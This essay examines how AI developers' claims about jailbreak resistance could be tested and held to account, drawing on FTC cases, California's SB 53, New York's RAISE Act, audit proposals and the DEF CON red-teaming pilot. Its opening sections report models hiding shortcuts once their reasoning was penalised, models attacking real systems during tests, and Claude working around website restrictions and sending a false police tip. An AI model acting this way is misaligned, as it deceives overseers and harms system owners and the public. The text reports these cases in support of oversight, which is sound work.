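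In that post, Google voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing mistake. During one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa gave customers a reason to doubt a model's written reasoning, which developers read to check for bad behaviour. The disclosure also supported Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning, so it was easier to publish than a mistake with no useful lesson.

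Anthropic has also disclosed a more serious problem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models might have believed that everything they attacked was simulated, but Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and released the transcript so that others could check its analysis.

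In October 2026 Anthropic reported more unintended actions, this time on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this was unacceptable.

These reports are good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish damaging findings, but the owners of the affected systems might have exposed the incidents anyway. OpenAI had made similar disclosures, which made it less risky for Anthropic to go public. Anthropic also judged the severity of its own incidents, describing them as narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use.

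At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026), the investigation concerns dangers their technology may pose to consumers. The FTC declined to comment further, so outsiders can't tell whether the July disclosures prompted the investigation, but a lawyer advising another developer would still notice that the disclosures came before the FTC's confirmation.

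### Late, thin and missing reports

| Model | Announced or released | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card at launch | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Google's Gemini 4 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 (Argon) | 13 days |

The companies had explanations for some of these gaps. Google had labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Neither explanation helps a customer who has already built a product on one of these models.

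Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a few pages long. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on jailbreak robustness for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. The gap for Gemini 4 may also be shorter than the table suggests, since a company can unveil a model before most customers can use it. But Google published its benchmark scores before the safety report. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered doubts about those scores the day after the unveiling, nearly two weeks before the safety report came out.

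xAI acknowledged in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that earlier Grok models had been willing to help with serious crime and that attackers could hijack them with injected instructions. It judged that Grok 4, with its new protections, posed a low overall risk. Admitting a fault in an old model does a company little harm and can even help sell the new one. Neither statement was available to customers when they bought access to Grok 4 in July.

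### Evidence has to come before the advertisement

US law requires a seller to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before publishing it, as the FTC confirmed in a 1984 policy statement. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement refers to tests, the seller must have at least the level of proof it advertises. If a seller advertises without a reasonable basis, favourable results obtained later don't undo the violation, though the FTC may consider them when deciding whether to bring a case.

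The standard is higher for claims about safety features. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, such claims need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The precedents it cites include cases about car brakes, where a false claim could kill someone. A filter that stops a model from helping to make a weapon also looks like a safety feature, but one that stops a shopping assistant from giving unauthorised discounts probably isn't.

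Three FTC cases show how the agency applies these rules to AI products. All three ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the companies had broken the law.

The case closest to jailbreaking concerns IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software lets people unlock home security systems. The company claimed that nobody could fool the software with a photo or video. The FTC alleged in *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that the company lacked the evidence for this claim. IntelliVision had also advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, although more than 100 algorithms had done better in US government tests. The FTC's order requires "competent and reliable testing" for future claims, and the company must keep any information that contradicts the results. A guardrail seller under a similar order would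 have to keep the results of failed tests as well as successful ones.

Gray Swan's advertisement that Cygnal has the highest block rate on the market resembles IntelliVision's accuracy claim. The FTC would find Gray Swan's claim harder to disprove, because no government agency ranks guardrail products the way one ranks facial recognition systems. But the FTC wouldn't have to disprove it, because under the 1984 policy a company breaks the law by making a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. Gray Swan may have comparative tests that it hasn't published.

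Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless objects. One scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. A guardrail seller could likewise advertise a block rate measured at a setting that causes too many false alarms for any customer to accept.

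Evolv had also advertised a test by a "fully independent third party", a university centre for sports security. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. According to NBC Chicago, a fuller report that the university released by mistake put the detection rate for knives at 58%. The settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting tests or their results and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it required no payment. Evolv denied wrongdoing and said that the FTC hadn't challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology (*Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, SecurityInfoWatch, 2024).

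The Evolv case matters most for vendor-run red teaming. A developer may have good reasons to help an outside firm plan a test, such as keeping dangerous material private. The legal risk comes from calling the result independent while hiding that help. Disclosing who paid, who chose the attacks and who could edit the report would remove much of that risk.

Workado claimed that its detector was more than 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a model trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, although customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time. In August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 for a final order that bars Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.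 The proposed order would also have required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

### Would "blocks 99% of attacks" survive?

A guardrail seller might advertise that its filter "blocks 99% of attacks" because it blocked 99 out of 100 in a test. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises that tests should fit the specific claim and that results should be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. With one miss in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's true block rate runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the filter could be missing five times as many attacks as the advertisement implies. To be 95% confident that the filter blocks at least 99% of attacks, the seller would need 299 attempts without a miss, or 473 with one.

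Automated attacks make it easy to run more attempts, but choosing the right ones is harder. Workado's detector may have worked well on academic text. Similarly, a filter may block 99% of a fixed list of old attacks but few adaptive ones, as the defence Spotlighting did when Nasr and colleagues tested it. A seller who tested only against the list would have an accurate figure but a poor basis for a general claim.

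The seller might reply that "attacks" meant the attacks in its test. In the IntelliVision case, Ferguson argued that a company that leaves an ambiguous word undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it. His argument concerned "bias" but applies equally to "attack" or "jailbreak". A buyer could reasonably take "99% of attacks" to include new ones, and perhaps repeated attempts by the same attacker. The FTC published Ferguson's statement with its analysis, but the statement was one commissioner's view and not a ruling.

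A narrower claim would be much safer: "In March, with default settings, our filter blocked 990 of 1,000 publicly known attacks and wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary requests." An accurate count of hours is not enough to support "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" if buyers would assume that testers attacked the product on sale. Participants in Fable 5's public bounty did not test the product on sale.

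Business customers have some protection under these rules. The FTC brought cases against IntelliVision, which sold to manufacturers and integrators, and Evolv, which sold to schools and stadiums, so Snowflake and Databricks can't assume they are exempt just because they sell to companies. Vague claims are harder to challenge than precise ones, because the FTC can check a published number but may find a promise of "robust" protection too general to treat as an objective claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard of proof for AI performance claims as still developing.

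Enforcement is also slow compared with how often AI products change, which can be every few months. The unfavourable Evolv report became public in autumn 2022, and the FTC acted in November 2024. In that time, an AI developer might replace its model several times and withdraw the original claim without having to defend it.

The FTC still pursues false AI claims. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a supposedly AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). It has also proposed a policy under which companies that alter a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws risk an enforcement action for deception (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the agency to drop the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers (Noble and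 Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety information whether or not they advertise it. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must report their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. A developer that already puts this information in its system cards complies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer that hired no outside evaluator also complies if it discloses that fact.

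The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. That is a small fine for a company of Anthropic's size, though a finding that it had misled the public would probably hurt it more. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, so a reader may learn that an evaluator took part but not how far the evaluator got.

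Most jailbreak claims fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly (2025), a single incident must threaten to kill or badly injure over 50 people or to destroy property worth over $1 billion, and the model must contribute to it in a particular way. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A misleading claim about safeguards against a hacker who directs the model at every step might therefore be legal under SB 53, even if the hacker could do enormous damage.

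Claims that a filter stops fraud, data leaks or prompt injection fit the definition even less. The law's main duties don't apply to Snowflake, Databricks or specialist guardrail sellers unless they train a large enough model themselves.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrow too. Mayer Brown (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. Anthropic said its models never tried to hide their actions during the incidents it disclosed in July, and nobody reported physical injuries, so the law probably didn't require those disclosures.

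One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That may be true of interviews and blog posts. But a large developer must publish a report, which it can keep short, when it releases a new frontier model, and the good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

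New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, when the Act is due to take effect, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it focuses on severe harm from the largest models and doesn't require developers to let outsiders test their safeguards.

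Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models. A developer can skip this step if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. The second exception is sensible while few firms can do the work, but it also allows models to go without independent assessment when evaluators are scarce.

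The code is voluntary, and developers can choose another way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk. Regulators may therefore see a failed test that customers never hear about. The safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", so a company that sells a filter but trains no such model has no duties under it.

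### SolarWinds and the cost of a written warning

In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, and tried to use the company's internal warnings against it. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and thousands of customers installed the update before the attack became public in December 2020.

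Part of the SEC's case against SolarWinds concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong passwords and tight limits on access to sensitive systems. The SEC compared the statement with internal presentations and messages in which employees warned about weak access controls. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claim about the Security Statement to continue. He dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts, partly because their praise for the company's security was too general for investors to rely on.

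The same comparison would be easy to make for an AI developer. Its public statement might be "no universal jailbreak found", and its internal warnings would be red-team reports, bounty submissions and transcripts from outside testers such as FAR.AI.

Engelmayer's ruling gives companies a reason to prefer vague boasts to precise ones. It may also discourage employees from putting warnings in writing, or encourage companies to run sensitive tests through their lawyers to try to keep the results confidential. Either response would make products less safe, because engineers can't fix flaws they aren't told about.

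But the surviving claim against SolarWinds depended on the difference between its website and its internal documents, not on anything it had candidly disclosed, and the company could have avoided the claim by correcting the website. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes its testers' partial successes alongside its headline result is safer from such a claim than one that publishes only the headline result, though one that publishes nothing specific may be safer still.

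The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without a trial, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Other judges can still consider Engelmayer's ruling, though it doesn't bind them. Anthropic has filed to list its shares, so its investors as well as its customers may soon compare its claims about safeguards with what its red team knew.

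## What independent verification would require

Buyers need to be able to check a developer's public claims before they sign a contract. A court can compare those claims with the developer's internal test results, but only after someone has sued. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, as saying that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testers solve only part of the problem, because the vendor could still choose the version they attack, drop a test that was going badly or keep the results private.

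### Eight conditions

The vendor has to specify exactly what it is claiming before testing starts. If it can define a jailbreak after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a definition that makes its product look safe. Scientists guard against this problem through pre-registration, which means writing down the question, the measure and the rule for success before they collect data. The *PREP-Eval v1.0* protocol adapts this practice to AI tests. It allows testers to depart from their plan but requires them to document and justify the change, which makes selective reporting easier to spot.

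Someone other than the vendor should choose the testers and control their pay. Gujarat's auditors became far more truthful under a system in which the plants no longer hired them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope the company will hire it again. They suggest that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, paid for by developers and started by their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund would also need a rule, such as random assignment, to stop developers from steering the money to lenient testers.

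Testers should attack the product that customers buy, with the same filters and settings. They may also need a version without the filters, so that they can tell whether an attack failed because the filters blocked it or because the model wasn't capable of the task. Some tests are better run from ordinary accounts than through special access, because a vendor that knows which accounts belong to testers may treat them differently. One example is a test of whether attackers can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts.

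A public register should list tests before they begin and keep the entries for any the vendor abandons. Buyers could then see, for example, whether a vendor had failed three tests before publishing a pass. Developers run automated tests constantly, so a register of every test would be too long to read. A workable rule might require registration of all tests by outsiders and bar vendors from advertising any test they hadn't registered in advance. The entries would not need to describe any attacks.

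Testers also need a right to publish after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, so that the vendor has time to fix a flaw but can't suppress the result. Brundage and colleagues report that confidential contracts govern almost all outside tests of AI, and that regulators and the public rarely see what those contracts allow testers to publish.

Someone other than the vendor should decide whether an attack succeeded and how serious it was. The vendor should still have a chance to respond, because it may know that an answer is wrong or came from another model. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft and have their objections recorded, with arbitration if the two sides can't agree.

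Results should expire when the product changes. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, though the industry hasn't agreed on what counts as material. Testers should also repeat attacks on an unchanged product because the same input can produce different outputs by chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out.

Finally, researchers who test without an invitation need legal protection, because otherwise a vendor can stop them by suing them or closing their accounts. Singh and colleagues found that US law did not protect people who test AI models in good faith. Legal protection would help little if the vendor decided whether a tester had broken the rules, as Anthropic could in its dispute with Cathedral.

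### Rewriting "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours"

A vendor could turn this claim into one that an outsider could check. The details below are invented.

| Part of the claim | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Product | The model sold to business customers on 1 March 2027, with its default filters and settings |
| Harm | Help with writing and spreading ransomware |
| Attackers | 60 professional security testers with at least three years' experience and no ties to the vendor |
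| Budget | 40 hours and $1,000 of computing for each person, who may use any software |
| Success | One technique that gets usable answers to at least eight of ten tasks, which the laboratory chose and sealed beforehand |
| Judges | Three outside specialists, deciding by majority |
| Tester and payer | A laboratory chosen by lot and paid from a common fund |
| Pay for attackers | $150 an hour, plus $20,000 for anyone who succeeds |
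| Publication | All results, including partial successes, within 90 days |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or its filters |

The vendor would claim that none of the 60 people will succeed, and a single success would refute that claim. If all 60 work separately and fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed in 40 hours is about 5%. The bound from the original 1,000 hours depends on how they were divided. If 25 people had each spent 40 hours, it would be 11%. If 1,000 people had each spent one hour, it would be 0.3%, but only for attackers who give up after an hour.

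Even a good product, one that only 1% of such testers could break, would fail the test 45% of the time. The vendor could ask for a rule that allowed one tester to succeed, which would lower the chance of failing to 24%, but the laboratory would then need 93 testers to support the same 5% bound.

Wages and computing for the 60 testers would cost $420,000, before any prizes or fees for the laboratory and judges. A large developer could easily afford that. A small guardrail seller could hire 20 testers instead, but even if none of them succeeded, the result would support only an upper bound of 14% on the testers' success rate.

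Even the full test would not measure jailbreak resistance in biology or against a government team that worked for six months. But a buyer would know that, because the claim includes these limits.

### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance and roughly estimate the costs.

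| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, test logs and staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples they check; sustained concealment |
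| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Highly sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Level 2 would help most with jailbreak-resistance claims. Auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, look for cherry-picked results and confirm that the model they tested was the one on sale. At level 1, they would mostly take the company's word on these points. One sample conclusion for level 1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is only a little more informative than "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours".

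In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 but considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible without much more research.

The proposal handles access and expiry well but doesn't say who should pay. It would also let a company fix problems before the auditor publishes. Customers would get a safer product, but they couldn't tell a company that passed on the first attempt from one that needed five unless the auditor also reported the original problems.

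The audits would cover whole companies, because a company can protect its flagship model well and still build a version with weaker guardrails for one customer. But they would apply only to developers whose models are within about a year of the best available, so they would not cover a company that sells only a filter.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, a non-profit. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, is less ambitious. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to use them.

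### Flaw reports

People can discover jailbreaks between scheduled audits. One technique may work on several companies' models, but the person who finds it usually has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three allowed anonymous reports.

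FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it. If a reporter sends the report to several organisations, the vendor can't suppress it as easily, because others also know about the flaw. But the form can't make a vendor respond or accept that a jailbreak is serious. It also collects only the flaws that people find, so it can't replace a register that includes unsuccessful tests.

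### The 2024 DEF CON pilot

In August 2024, DEF CON tried a more direct way to check a vendor's claims. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The organisers asked participants to disprove statements in OLMo's model card, which describes what the model should and shouldn't do. For example, the card claimed that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer couldn't disprove that, but if the claim were true, a fair sample of 20 such questions would produce four or more failures less than 2% of the time.

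In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the prize for best single submission explains that he began with jailbreaks but did better when he looked for flaws in OLMo's model card. The card didn't say whether people could use the model for legal advice. He showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and invented laws, and the Allen Institute for AI changed the card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, had already ruled out legal advice. A vendor that keeps its exclusions in a separate document can always say that a failure was out of scope.

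The pilot's judging was less independent than planned. Hugging Face's *Structured Harm Reporting in AI* (2024) announced that an independent panel would mediate disputes. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* said the vendor would rule on each report first and outside experts would help with disagreements. According to McGregor and colleagues, a vendor panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, decided which reports to accept. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions, but the pilot is weak evidence about how an independent panel would perform.

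The panel also changed the rules partway through. During the first day it introduced $50 rewards for single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants could then mass-produce small jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying for them at the end of that day. Ending the small rewards was sensible and encouraged better evidence, but a commercial vendor could use the same power to make rewards harder to earn when testers were doing too well.

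The organisers' log of every prompt and answer worked better. It kept participants from reporting only the attempts where the model failed, and spot checks found several reports whose data didn't support their arguments. A complete record therefore protects vendors from exaggerated findings as well as buyers from exaggerated claims.

While reviewing reports, the panel found that the organisers had connected OLMo's filter more permissively than intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants hadn't known how the filter was connected. The mistake resembles Anthropic's installation error in its 2024 bounty and is another reason to test the assembled product.

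### Standards and certificates

Testing organisations have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025, METR, RAND and six other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client, and protects their freedom to choose their methods. Such a standard makes it harder for vendors to dictate the terms of a test, but it can't require them to commission one.

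OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, wrote *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help companies choosing a red-teaming firm or tool distinguish meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" services. The warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work and promises of complete coverage, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. Good firms produce reproducible results and have people check the most serious findings. These criteria help a buyer judge a tester's skill, but a skilled tester may still have a reason to please the vendor.

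AIUC-1, a certificate launched in 2025 for AI agents, links testing to insurance. The company behind it, AIUC, writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings paid for by the issuer. Vendors choose which agent to certify and which AIUC-accredited auditor will review their documents.

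AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused an insured loss. That gives them a real incentive to test carefully, which red-teaming firms and rating agencies usually lack. The incentive is probably weakest for the worst harms. If a jailbroken agent helps someone attack a hospital, much of the damage may fall on people the policy doesn't cover. AIUC also repeats its technical tests every quarter, more often than most schemes do.

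A certificate can easily become another vague claim. ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voice agents, advertises that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". That averages 417 tests per category. Even if the agents passed them all, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in an average category would be 0.7%, and that bound would apply only to similar attacks. ElevenLabs is also a technical contributor to the standard, according to its guide *What is AIUC-1?*. Its experience may improve the requirements, but it is helping to write rules for its own product.

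### Government testers

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so their testers don't need a vendor's fees. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff at more than 100 and its budget at £66 million a year, and report that CAISI in the United States has far fewer resources. Both institutes have tested models before release, and some developers have given government institutes internal documents or access to a model's written reasoning.

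That access is still voluntary, as Anthropic showed when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute publishes more than its counterparts, but still a limited amount. It says the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency about methods while keeping dangerous details and insights about jailbreaks private. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute also asks testers to state whether their results apply to ordinary users or to skilled attackers, which many jailbreak-resistance claims leave out.

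A tester that is independent of vendors may still be subject to political influence. CAISI is part of the department that restricted Fable 5, and buyers know CAISI's verdict on the safeguards only from Anthropic. Buyers could rely more on a testing institute that published its findings under its own name, on a schedule fixed in advance.

Governments' priorities also change. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says the network has refocused on the science of evaluation, to build trust and support "confident adoption". Better measurement would help buyers, but a government that wants businesses to adopt AI has some reason to prefer reassuring results, and one in a dispute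 with a developer may prefer alarming ones. These incentives are a reason not to make one government the only judge, though they don't mean that either institute has altered a finding.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. They argue that most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that dividing the work would avoid giving one institution too much power. Their model would still need government testers for some work, such as testing that depends on secret intelligence about attackers.

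### Objections

Published attacks can help criminals. As with the biology bounties, that is a reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but not the result. Attackers may still learn from the result alone which product to try, so the fixed delay before publication matters. A longer delay may be reasonable for biology.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Businesses planning a merger handle this risk by letting a small team study confidential files in a closed environment. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both sides during a test, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Testers also need to protect their attacks, since a vendor could train its model on them. Testers could give the vendor enough attacks to repair the flaw and keep the rest for retesting.

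Skilled testers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Cheap automated tests, such as FAR.AI's minimum standard, could first screen out products that fail against known attacks. Experts could then concentrate on products that vendors claim can resist determined attackers.

Test results go out of date quickly, and a vendor that updates its filter every month can't pay for a $420,000 test each time. It could run a smaller set of sealed attacks after each update and repeat the full test only if the results changed or the vendor replaced the model. Between full tests, it would have to advertise a weaker claim.

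Outside auditors can also become too close to the companies they audit. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers, but having so few potential clients also makes auditors more reluctant to offend any of them. FAR.AI can maintain its own 10% cap on income from developers because philanthropists provide most of its funding. Where auditors depend on vendors, a second team should repeat some of their tests, and a public body should be able to withdraw their accreditation.

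Singh and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure could also lead companies to run fewer or easier tests, and cite organisations that took vulnerable machines offline before security exercises. This is a serious objection to making vendors publish tests they design themselves, but a weaker one if someone else sets the test and the vendor can't cancel it without leaving a record.

### What a business buyer can ask for today

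A single customer can't set up a public register or a common fund, but it can put questions to a vendor before signing:

- Which version, filters and settings did the testers attack, and are they the ones we would get?
- Who chose the testers, who paid them, and could you edit or block their report?
- How many outside tests have you commissioned in the past year, including any that you stopped or haven't published?
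- What counted as a successful jailbreak, and how many attempts fell just short?
- Did the testers adapt their attacks to your defences, and how many ordinary requests did the filters block at the same settings?
- What have you changed since the test, and who has retested it?

If the vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate, Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools and model versions it covers and asking for the latest quarterly results. A certificate for "the agent" may not apply to the product the customer will use.

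A contract can fill some of the gaps in a vendor's answers. It should let the customer test the product and publish the results after a fixed delay, regardless of any benchmark restrictions in the vendor's standard terms. It should also require the vendor to notify the customer when it loosens a filter or replaces the model, and let the customer end the contract if the product does badly on a retest. Small customers may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms, but large companies and governments do.

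Vendors may refuse to answer some of the questions, especially those about unpublished tests. Because a vendor that ran no other tests could say so, refusing to answer is more suspicious than not mentioning such tests.
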